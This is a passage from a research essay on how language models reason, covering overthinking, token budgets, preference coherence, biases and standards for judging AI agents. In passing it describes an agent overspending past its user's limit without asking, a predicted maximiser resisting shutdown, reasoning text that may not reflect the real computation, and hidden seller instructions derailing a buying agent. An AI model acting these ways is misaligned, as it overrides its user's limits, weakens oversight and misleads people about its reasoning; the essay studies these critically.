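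Human working memory can hold only a few items, and having to remember a pattern of dots disrupts people's reasoning. A model's written steps are more like a sheet of paper. The model could probably look back at the pattern whenever it needed to, so the same memory load would reveal little about its reasoning.

Evans and Stanovich's second defining feature, keeping suppositions separate from beliefs, is harder to check. A model working on the puzzle about Anne may write "suppose Anne is married", follow the consequences, and then suppose the opposite. Dropping the first supposition suggests that the model keeps it separate from its beliefs, but the text doesn't show how the model represents either one internally.

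Some theorists think Type 2 thinking requires consciousness, although consciousness is not part of the definition. *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory* (2026) predicts that Type 2 thinking does require it if unconscious processing can combine meanings only to a limited extent. On that theory, we would need to know whether a model is conscious before we could call its reasoning Type 2.

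Most dual-process theories hold that people begin to deliberate when their first answer feels doubtful, whereas some reasoning models deliberate about every question. In Kraishan's experiments on bias, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at length even when its reasoning limit was set to zero. Because this reasoning runs automatically, it is more like Type 1 processing in this one respect.

A model also produces its reasoning and its answer with the same network, one token after another. Whether this makes it unlike a person is unsettled, because psychologists disagree about whether intuition and reasoning come from different kinds of mechanism. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber started out with a dual-process theory but later denied that they do. If Mercier and Sperber are right, people don't have a separate System 2 either.

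### Do the same problems take both of them longer?

*The Cost of Thinking Is Similar Between Large Reasoning Models and Humans* (De Varda and colleagues, 2025) compares people with models more directly, by looking at which problems each spends longest on. The study used seven kinds of reasoning task and found that models wrote more reasoning tokens on the problems that took people more time.

Three replies followed in 2026, and *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) summarises them. Marin Dujmović rightly objected that a correlation in behaviour doesn't show that people and models work in similar ways. For example, a child who multiplies in columns and a program that multiplies by repeated addition will both take longer over 37 × 46 than over 3 × 4, because the first problem needs more steps by either method.

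Ivan Vankov and colleagues reported that raising the models' reasoning effort hardly changed their accuracy on five of six tasks. If the extra tokens don't improve the answers, it is odd to describe them as the effort needed to find the answers. However, a model that already gets nearly everything right has little room to improve, and Wang had to leave out arithmetic for that reason. Y. Hu suggested that the reasoning text may be partly a performance that models learn because training rewards it.

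De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation still needs explaining, and that reasoning length is linked to accuracy. Both sides can be right, because the correlation is evidence that reasoning length reflects how demanding a problem is but doesn't show that a model stops thinking for the reasons a person would.

### What happens when they get stuck?

Wang studied this second question using de Varda's data. A person and a model could both spend longer on hard problems overall, even if the person quickly gave up on the hopeless ones and the model never did. To detect such a difference, Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

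The main test used 400 visual puzzles. In each one, people work out from examples the rule that changes one coloured grid into another, then apply it to a new grid. The data covered 4,091 human attempts and six reasoning models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

Across puzzles, Wang found a weak match of the same kind that de Varda and colleagues found. The correlation between the time people took and the length of the model's reasoning was 0.16 to 0.30 for the five models with enough data, and −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning stage.

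On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones, while models' failed attempts lasted about 26 per cent longer than their successful ones. When Wang analysed both groups together, the ratio of successful to failed durations was about half as large for models as for people (a difference of −0.66 log units, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50).

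Successful and failed attempts have to be compared on the same puzzle because differences in difficulty between puzzles hide the human pattern. People solve easy puzzles quickly and often, which lowers the average time of successful attempts across puzzles. When Wang pooled all the puzzles, successful and failed human attempts took about the same time on average.

Some people seem to have given up early. In the fastest quarter of failed attempts, the median person changed the grid 16 times, compared with 79 times in the slowest quarter. The quick failures could also have been careless mistakes, since the data don't record what people were thinking. The models' failed attempts contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful attempts of the same length.

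Two other tasks gave less clear results. On short stories that call for a judgement about physical or social situations, the difference was in the same direction, at −0.41, though the human half of the pattern could be due to chance. The third task asked for yes-or-no judgements about how things are related. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer in both groups. A joint analysis still found a difference of −0.97, but this figure is uncertain because each model made only five to eight errors.

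The result on visual puzzles is solid for the models Wang tested, but those models are no longer among the best. They also failed most of the puzzles. DeepSeek-R1, for example, got 237 of its 298 scored answers wrong. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang was comparing different models on the same puzzle, and we can't tell whether a single model would write more when it fails a puzzle than when it solves the same one.

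Wang explains the difference in terms of the value of computation. A person who sees no promising next step may judge that another minute of thought isn't worth the effort. A model may carry on because its training has made further reasoning look worthwhile, or has rewarded long responses for their own sake. Accepting some long failures can still be reasonable if the model can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed and long ones succeed often enough to justify persisting.

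To test whether a model overthinks, Wang proposes giving it the same questions many times with randomly chosen token limits. If accuracy keeps rising with the limit, the extra reasoning is useful. If accuracy levels off while the text keeps growing, the model is overthinking, which means it keeps reasoning after the benefit no longer justifies the extra tokens.

### Is the written reasoning a record of the thinking?

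All these studies treat a model's written reasoning as evidence of what the model is doing, but it may be poor evidence. A model performs an enormous number of calculations to produce each token, and the reader sees only the token. Training also does little to make the written reasoning describe those calculations accurately. According to Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek trained R1 by rewarding correct final answers. Text that leads to a correct answer earns the reward whether or not it describes how the model reached that answer.

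People have a similar problem, as Wason and Evans suspected when they asked people to explain which cards they had chosen.

A model's written reasoning can help it reach an answer without accurately recording how it got there. DeepSeek-V3 failed without written steps, which shows that the steps helped to produce its answers. But a model might reach an answer early and write the rest to fit, or use a clue that it never mentions. Wang cites several papers that question how closely the text follows the hidden computation, including one by Valmeekam and colleagues on the effectiveness of "reasonless" tokens. The length of the text is therefore a better measure of how much a model has computed than of what it was computing.

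### Does adapting to difficulty show a sense of cost?

Hu and colleagues argue that models learn to use their thinking efficiently without any reward for doing so. Their puzzles are like working out which two of eight switches control a lamp. The lamp is on when both of those switches are up, and you are given a list of trials, each showing the positions of all eight switches and whether the lamp was on.

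One method is to check each of the 28 possible pairs against the trials. The other is to take each trial in turn and cross out every pair it rules out. If four switches are up in the first trial and the lamp is on, both switches that matter must be among those four, so only six pairs are left. The second method is faster, but you have to keep track of all the remaining pairs.

Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 such puzzles, with 3 to 16 candidates, to two reasoning models and two related models without a separate reasoning stage. With few candidates, the models mostly checked one pair at a time. As the number of candidates grew, they shifted towards crossing pairs out.

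The exception is a puzzle in which the lamp is on when exactly one of the two switches is up. The same first trial then leaves 16 pairs, so crossing out is much less useful. The DeepSeek models used it less on puzzles like this than on the others, and the Qwen models hardly used it at all. So the models were responding to more than the size of the puzzle.

The evidence that resource rationality emerges by itself when models reason at length is much weaker than the "compelling evidence" Hu and colleagues claim. They never measured how much effort either method took the models. They inferred that crossing out must take too much effort in the exceptional puzzles because the models avoided it, but this kind of explanation can make almost any choice look efficient. The models may simply have learned from human-written solutions which method suits which puzzle. The strategy classifications may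 also contain errors, because another language model made them, and it agreed with human judges on 86 of 100 test cases.

To show that a model weighs effort against reward, an experimenter has to keep the problem the same and change either the penalty for thinking longer or the value of a right answer. Such a model should think less when the penalty rises and more when a right answer is worth more.

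### One budget for a whole exam

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, did vary the value of answers. They gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with a single limit on reasoning tokens for the whole exam. The models could see every question and its point value, and were told to maximize their total score. They could answer in any order, skip questions and come back to them.

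A good strategy is to start with the questions worth the most points per token. A model should answer a 15-point question that takes 1,000 tokens before a 5-point question that takes 4,000, whatever their order in the exam.

Fan and colleagues tested five open-weight models, based on Qwen and DeepSeek-R1, and two versions of DeepSeek-V4. The first three rows of the table give the average correlation between the number of tokens a model spent on a question and a feature of that question. The last row compares the models' scores with their scores when each question had its own equal share of the budget.

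| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Score compared with equal shares | +2.6 points | −0.4 points | −5.0 points |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order until they ran out of tokens. In the longest exams, the five models with public weights did substantial work on only 40 per cent of the questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on only 23 per cent. The models used more tokens on harder questions, but this effect shrank when tokens were scarcer, which suggests that they used the extra tokens because they were already working on a hard question, rather than because they had planned to.

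The models also did no better than chance at choosing which questions to work on. In one set of ten-question exams, 59 per cent of the questions a model worked on were among those that would earn it the most points per token, the same share that random choice would produce. About a third of all reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model got wrong even when it could use up to 40,960 tokens on that question alone.

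Question order mattered most when the hardest questions came first and were worth the least. The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower with this order than with the opposite one. They could have moved on to the easier and more valuable questions, but usually didn't.

In exams with 20 questions, telling the five models with public weights to plan raised the share of questions they worked on from 40 to 54 per cent. But they spread their tokens more evenly rather than directing them to the questions worth more points, and the correlation between a question's point value and the tokens used on it fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

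This is strong evidence against the idea that these models weigh costs and benefits well, because a simple rule did better in long exams (last row of the table). Part of the rule's advantage may come from showing the model one question at a time, which also keeps the questions from interfering with each other. Fan and colleagues didn't test people or the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and people also tend to start exams at the first question. A model's exam strategy may also depend on whether its developer trained it on several questions at once.

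### Charging for tokens

One remedy is to penalize a model during training for each token it writes. Suppose it earns 1 for a right answer and loses 0.0001 per token. Another 2,000 tokens then reduce its reward by 0.2, so they are worthwhile only if they raise its chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. De Sabbata and colleagues built on this principle in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, which Zhang describes as using the value of computation to make reasoning selective.

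A penalty per token should discourage pointless reasoning, but someone has to choose its size. If it is too large, the model will stop before solving problems it could have solved. Using the same penalty for every question also can't make a model work harder on important ones unless the reward for a right answer rises with importance.

### Learning to skip a question

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to decide whether a problem is worth attempting. The model either skips the problem or, before solving it, predicts whether the solution will take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512. In a second stage of training, it receives a reward for a problem only if both its answer and its length prediction are correct.

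They tested the model on exams of three mathematics problems, each worth one point. Unlike in Fan's exams, the model had to take the problems in order and couldn't go back. The table shows the average score out of 3. The middle row is for a version rewarded only for correct answers, and its first figure is calculated from the other results.

| Training | 512 tokens, easy problems first | 512 tokens, hard problems early | 1,024 tokens, hard problems early |
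|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Rewards for correct answers only | about 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.19 |
| Predicting length and skipping | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.12 |

With 512 tokens, the untrained model lost almost three quarters of its score when hard problems came early, while the model that had learned to skip lost only 14 per cent. The latter also scored far higher than the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 0.49 on the same papers without special training.

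However, much of the improvement came from ordinary training on mathematics. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised the score from 0.15 to 0.68, and did slightly better than the full method when the budget was 1,024 tokens. Learning to skip problems is most useful when there isn't enough time for all of them. Because every problem was worth the same, the experiment doesn't show whether a model can also learn to favour valuable questions.

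### An outside controller

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, left the reasoning model unchanged and trained a second, smaller model, the controller, to supervise it. At the ends of paragraphs, the controller reads the reasoning and either lets the model continue or instructs it to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or stop and answer. During training, the controller received a bonus for short reasoning only when the answer was right, so stopping the model too early to answer correctly earned no bonus.

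On seven tests of mathematics, science and programming, the controller shortened the output of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 by 53.3 per cent and raised the model's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. It also worked on models it hadn't been trained with, such as Qwen3-14B, where it cut the output by about half and raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

These results are good evidence of overthinking, because the models did better with less reasoning. A model that keeps reasoning after it has found the right answer can switch to a wrong one, or reach its length limit before it finishes. But accuracy didn't improve for every model. With the controller, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote 46 per cent less on four of the tests, and its accuracy went from 62.3 to 62.1 per cent.

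The total saving is also smaller than these percentages suggest, because they count only the reasoning model's text and not the computation the controller uses to read that text as it is generated. Still, the controller has only 4 billion parameters, and it can be trained once and used with several models without retraining them. It handles one question at a time, so it wouldn't by itself divide a budget among the questions on an exam.

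### What can a user control?

Developers of commercial models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, offer settings that let customers partly decide how much effort a model spends on reasoning. Such controls don't always have much effect. For example, Kraishan found that raising the token limit did not make GPT-5.1 reason for longer.

An effort level also doesn't specify a price or the value of a right answer. If someone sent 20 questions of unequal importance in one high-effort request, a model that behaved like those in Fan's exams would spend most of its effort on the first few. It would be safer to send the questions separately, with high effort for the important ones and low effort for the rest. The customer would then decide how to divide the effort, which the models in the exams did badly, and the customer is usually a better judge than the model of which answers matter.

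## Which standards should govern how AI systems reason?

Customers who decide how much effort a model spends also need a way to judge whether it reasoned well. They could apply standards from the debates about human reasoning and ask whether its answers are consistent, whether it used limited resources well, or whether it succeeds at its task. For a machine, they could also ask whether it does what its job requires or whether it reasons as a person would. The same answer can meet one of these standards and fail another.

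### Circular preferences and money pumps

The usual argument for coherence is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one unit to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with C. It pays one unit to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It now has C again and is three units poorer, and the same trades can be repeated for as long as it keeps these preferences and can pay.

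Some AI safety researchers predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility. They argue that any agent whose choices don't maximise expected utility is open to losses of this kind, and that sufficiently advanced systems won't be. The prediction matters because many of these researchers expect a maximiser to acquire power and resist being switched off, since both help with almost any goal.

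In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that nobody has proved the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, is about which preferences fit expected utility, not about losing money. The money pumps are separate arguments that rest on assumptions about how an agent will trade.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a gap in its preferences. It could then trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and later trade the album for the egg alone, leaving it a dollar worse off.

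The agent can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It gave up the egg with the dollar, so it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. It loses nothing by refusing, because it never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley shows that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades. The policy therefore doesn't protect an agent with circular preferences. It also requires a record of past offers, which an AI agent that starts each task with an empty memory won't have.

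Incomplete preferences cause another problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent scores every option in two ways, and prefers one option to another only if its average is higher on both scores. One option is sure to score 3 and 3. Another is a coin toss that scores either 6 and 2 or 2 and 6, so it averages 4 and 4. The agent prefers the toss, even though it prefers neither of the toss's possible results to the sure option. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, with a rich enough range of outcomes, agents with incomplete preferences can't both satisfy the independence axiom and avoid preferences like this. It recommends looking for a theory without independence. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, also want to revise decision theory, because people routinely have incomplete preferences.

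Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness works on AI systems, but doubts that avoiding every pump is worth the effort. Company boards vote by majority, which can give them circular preferences even if each member is consistent, yet they survive in ruthless markets. A pump does no harm unless someone knows the agent's preferences and is able and willing to exploit them. Perfect coherence also gives no protection against false information, and developers could put the same effort into teaching an agent about financial markets. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation will push AI systems towards coherence, mostly in situations where losses are likely, without making them fully coherent.

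That forecast is reasonable, and it suggests treating coherence as a useful check on a system but not as the whole standard, since an agent can be perfectly coherent and still always buy its user the least suitable product.

### Are models' preferences becoming more coherent?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's choices across many scenarios fit a single utility function. They reported that the fit improved as models became more capable.

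Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that newer models choose consistently. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. A single ranking fitted to some of a model's choices correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the rest.

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. The models wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the result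 76.8 per cent of the time. A model's choices can therefore be coherent without revealing a goal that it works towards.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found less coherence in seven models with public weights. Each model compared every pair among 50 items, with several wordings and in both orders. If a model has one ranking and some random noise, and picks X over Y 70 per cent of the time and Y over Z 80 per cent of the time, it should pick X over Z at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule far too often for noise to explain. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

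Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had several consistent rankings and used one at a time. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time:

- X, then Y, then Z
- Y, then Z, then X
- Z, then X, then Y

An AI system that uses several rankings can pick X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each two thirds of the time. Majority votes can produce such cycles for the same reason. Models with several rankings often predicted new choices better than models with one. The number of rankings needed varied a great deal between AI systems and tasks. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the moral dilemmas and about three for judging jokes, while a small version of DeepSeek-R1 needed nearly five for the dilemmas.

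These results don't contradict Zhou and Ackerman's, because a single ranking can predict most choices even when the exceptions follow a pattern. The two teams also used different models and questions. Together, the three studies suggest that capable models often choose consistently between simple outcomes, but not that all their preferences are merging into one utility function.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied coherence in a different sense, which concerns a model's errors and not its preferences. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which doesn't. Their measure is

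error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model can improve and still become more incoherent by this measure, which divides variance by total error. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error falls from 10 to 3, but incoherence rises from 0.40 to 0.67.

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that when advanced systems fail on complex tasks, the failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than deliberate plots. The leading models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are now old, so the forecast needs testing on current ones.

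### Which limits excuse a machine?

The case for bounded standards is that no computer can meet the ideal ones. Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, as in Cherniak's truth tables, so a computer a million times faster could list the combinations for only about 20 more facts in the same time. Exact probabilistic reasoning has no known shortcut that always works. Bales notes that a machine can make the calculations feasible by describing the world more coarsely, but it then misses details.

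Besides limited computing power, every AI agent has a limited set of actions, interfaces and permissions, as Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. A buying agent that can't see delivery times hasn't reasoned badly if the parcel arrives late, although it should perhaps have told the user that it couldn't check them.

However, a shortcut that is reasonable for a person may not be reasonable for a machine. A person who imagines one possible traffic jam before picking a route may be using her time well, but saving time doesn't justify a model's running only one simulation when it could run a hundred in a second. The model may also have limits that people lack, such as no memory of yesterday's conversation. Anyone who defends a model's shortcut as a good use of resources needs to measure that model's resources rather than rely on psychological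 measurements of people.

If a company saves money by giving a medical model very few reasoning tokens, the model may make the best possible use of them and still give dangerous advice. The model would meet the bounded standard, so the standard must also cover the company's decision to set that limit.

### When is a model's answer a bias?

Thorstad (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, extends the dispute over human biases to machines. He recommends doubting many reports of bias in models but accepting well-supported biases, such as framing effects, as real faults. A revised version of the underlying paper, *Cognitive bias in large language models*, defends models in three other cases.

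In one study, researchers trained GPT-3 on descriptions of pairs of drugs, 85 per cent of which reported no interaction. They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and asked the model to choose among five labels. They expected an unbiased model to choose each label 20 per cent of the time, and called any departure from that availability bias. Thorstad replies that a sensible reasoner who knows nothing about two drugs should guess that they don't interact, since most pairs don't. After training on the full set of about 25,000 examples, the model chose "no interaction" 72 per cent of the time, which is below the true rate of 85 per cent. His defence works less well for a version trained on 100 examples, which chose that label 98 per cent of the time.

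In another case, researchers showed programming models a wrong partial solution before asking for a right one, and the models often copied parts of it. Thorstad thinks this isn't anchoring bias, because the partial solution was relevant and programmers rarely try to mislead their own tools. His argument is good for these experiments, but it wouldn't apply to Qwen3-8B, which followed numbers that Jhang had told it were random.

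The third case is Wason's selection task. DeepMind's model Chinchilla often chose the cards that people choose, and Thorstad applies Oaksford and Chater's argument that those cards are the most informative to turn over. He adds that if two very different kinds of mind give the same answer, it is more likely to be a reasonable answer than a shared mistake. The agreement between people and language models would be stronger evidence if the two were independent, but language models learn from text that people wrote.

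The four explanations of human error also apply to models, and researchers can test them more easily than they can with people.

| Explanation | What it means for a model | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing slip | The answer varies by chance | Ask the same question many times |
| Limited capacity | The model has too few tokens or lacks a tool | Raise the limit or add a calculator |
| Wrong norm | The "error" is a sensible use of information | Check whether it helps in real use |
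| Different question | The model reads the wording differently | Reword the question |

Rathkopf (2026) warns in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers often overlook outside factors that make a competent model fail. Checking for limited capacity and misunderstood wording would catch many of these factors.

Asking a system the same question several times and averaging its answers can also reduce error. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. If bias² is 4 and variance is 8, averaging eight answers cuts the total error from 12 to 5, and no number of answers can bring it below 4. Averaging is impractical when each attempt changes the world, as a purchase does.

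Thorstad counts something as a bias in a model if it would be a bias in a person. This is a fair way to assess claims that machines have human biases. But it is too lenient as a general standard, because a machine may lack the limits that excuse a person.

### Judging a system by its results

Thorstad also argues that a model's performance where people use it matters more than its performance in the laboratory. A programming model that makes mistakes on deliberately misleading code may still be excellent in an office where nobody writes such code. This is Gigerenzer's ecological standard, and it suits AI because developers can often measure success over thousands of real tasks.

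However, two agents with the same success rate may fail in different ways, as Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) point out in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*. Suppose two agents each complete 90 out of 100 purchases correctly. One fails at random, while the other fails whenever a seller hides instructions in a product page. The second agent will do much worse once more sellers start doing this. Upreti and colleagues therefore propose changing one thing at a time, such as a tool's output or an earlier fact, to find out which part of an agent fails.

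Success also depends on who judges it. The shop may count a sale as success, the developer a task completed cheaply, and the user a product that still works after a year.

### Standards that come with a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. They reject the common view that a system should simply satisfy people's preferences, because preferences change, conflict from one situation to the next, and are sometimes incomplete. Expected utility theory also gives no way to judge which preferences are acceptable. For example, a client may want an accountant to hide some income, but a good accountant will refuse.

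Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want narrow AI systems to follow criteria for their particular task, and general assistants to follow the ideal of a good assistant. Their proposal is mainly about what AI systems should aim for, but a system's role also affects how it should reason. A quiz program should give the most likely answer, but a medical assistant should first rule out dangerous causes of a symptom, even unlikely ones.

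That ideal is vague. A user, a shop and a developer may all have a stake in a buying agent but disagree about what a good one does. Negotiation can settle this only after someone has decided who takes part and what happens if the participants can't agree.

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) raises the more radical objection that systems trained with human feedback can't follow norms at all. Such training combines politeness, accuracy, safety and everything else into a single reward. Sarma concludes that the system can't treat any boundary as absolute, because enough reward of another kind would always outweigh it.

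This argument goes too far, because rewarding a system for certain behaviour in training doesn't mean the finished system weighs up rewards whenever it acts. Hägele and colleagues argue that it takes considerable effort to make a language model behave like an optimiser at all. Even if Sarma is right about the model, a developer can enforce limits outside it. For example, payment software can block every purchase above €75, whether or not the model follows the limit.

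### Working out what imperfect people want

Sometimes a system should be able to reason as people do, including their mistakes. If a company uses a model to predict how customers will answer the bat-and-ball problem, the model should often predict the common mistake, ten cents, rather than the correct answer, five cents. An assistant also has to infer what its user wants from choices the user may have made carelessly.

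The usual method assumes that people tend to choose what they value but make random errors. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most AI researchers use a formula in which

probability of choosing c ∝ exp(β × expected utility of c)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose one product has a utility of 2 and another has a utility of 1. The person chooses the first 50 per cent of the time if β is 0, 73 per cent if β is 1, and 95 per cent if β is 3. A system can use the same model to estimate utilities from observed choices.

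The method fails when errors are systematic. A user who keeps preselected travel insurance nine times out of ten seems to value it highly, but may never notice the box. The system also can't learn both a person's errors and her wishes from her choices alone. If β and all the utilities change sign, the formula gives the same probabilities, so the system can't distinguish a person who usually picks what she wants from one who usually picks what she hates. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem.

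The system therefore needs some assumption about the mistakes people make. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest resource rationality, which implies that people are more likely to err when care takes effort and little is at stake. The insurance is an example, since checking the box is a chore and the sum is small. A system can use a theory of human error without making the same errors itself. The main limit on human-like reasoning as a standard is that it suits predicting people but usually not advising them.

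The assistant could also ask users to describe their wishes, but *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that the preference judgements models derive from such descriptions are inconsistent with one another. Software that maximises a utility function built from these judgements may therefore maximise something the user never expressed.

The assistant could instead leave the decision to the user. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses when an uncertain agent should defer to another party. No other policy is clearly better than deferring if that party is rational, but the best policy depends on the case if the party is only boundedly rational.

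Suppose an AI agent is considering a purchase that is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4 to its user. If the agent buys at once, the average result is 1. If it first asks a user who always decides correctly, the average is 3. If the user decides wrongly 40 per cent of the time, asking also averages 1, and if the user is wrong more often, it averages less. But the agent rarely knows how often its user is wrong, so this result doesn't justify it in no longer asking. The calculation also leaves out that the user may care about making the decision.

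### Why some researchers don't want a maximiser

Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want. A powerful agent that maximises a slightly wrong measure of success may find the one action that exploits the mistake. An agent that maximises customer ratings per euro, for example, might buy from whichever seller is best at faking ratings. Some safety researchers would therefore prefer an agent that settles for a good enough score.

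Simon's satisficer stops searching because searching takes time and effort. A man selling his house this way would gladly take a higher offer if getting it took no extra effort. The AI safety version of a satisficer should stop even when searching takes no effort, because a very high score may be a sign that something has gone wrong.

A threshold allows moderate actions, but it doesn't rule out extreme ones that also meet it. Armstrong pointed out in 2011 that a satisficer might build a maximiser if that were an easy way to reach its target. An agent that tries to make success as certain as possible is also a maximiser, and might order ten kettles to be sure that one arrives.

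In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a different design, the quantilizer. It starts from the actions a trusted source, such as a careful person, might take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighting each by how likely the source was to take it. This means the quantilizer is never more than 1/q times as likely as the source to take any given action.

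Suppose a careful shopper is equally likely to make any of 1,000 purchases, and the highest-scoring one is a fraud. A maximiser always picks the fraud, while the careful shopper picks it 0.1 per cent of the time. A quantilizer with q set to 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring purchases, so it picks the fraud 1 per cent of the time.

The protection weakens as the agent acts more often. Over 100 independent purchases, the quantilizer has a 63 per cent chance of meeting the fraud at least once, compared with 10 per cent for the careful shopper. A larger q is safer but gives up more of the benefit of choosing well. A quantilizer also can't use a solution that its source would never have tried, so a company competing with maximisers may not want one.

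How much these designs would help depends on how AI systems fail. If Hägele and colleagues are right that most failures on hard tasks will be inconsistent, a limit on maximising would prevent few of them. But they measured this on tasks with clear targets, and they worry that errors in the goal itself could cause most failures when the goal is badly specified.

### One purchase, five verdicts

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy headphones for a flight on Friday, and to check before spending more than €75. The shop sells 40 pairs, and reading about each pair costs one cent in computing.

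A hasty agent reads about the first two of 40 pairs of headphones and buys one for €80 without asking the user. It would have bought the other if the shop had listed those two in the opposite order. The headphones arrive on time and the user loves them. A careful agent reads about all 40 pairs, would make the same choice whatever order they were listed in, and gets the user's approval to spend €80. The ratings turn out to be fake, and the headphones break on the user's flight.

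| Standard | Hasty agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Fails, because the order of the list changed its choice | Passes |
| Good use of limited resources | Fails, because 38 cents of reading was worth even a one-in-ten chance of saving €10 | Passes |
| Success | Passes | Fails |
| Role | Fails, because it overspent without asking | Passes |
| Human-like reasoning | Passes as an imitation of a hurried shopper | Fails, because few people would read 40 descriptions |

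The hasty agent's second failure, stopping after two pairs, depends on its being a machine, since a person who needed a minute to read about each pair might have been right to stop there. The agent's good result doesn't excuse its overspending, because the user set the limit to avoid relying on the agent's judgement.

One broken pair is weak evidence against the careful agent. If it keeps trusting fake ratings for 1,000 purchases, the success standard should count for much more, however consistent its choices are. Its developer should then teach it to check reviews elsewhere, a need the developer would not have seen from the other standards because the agent passed them.
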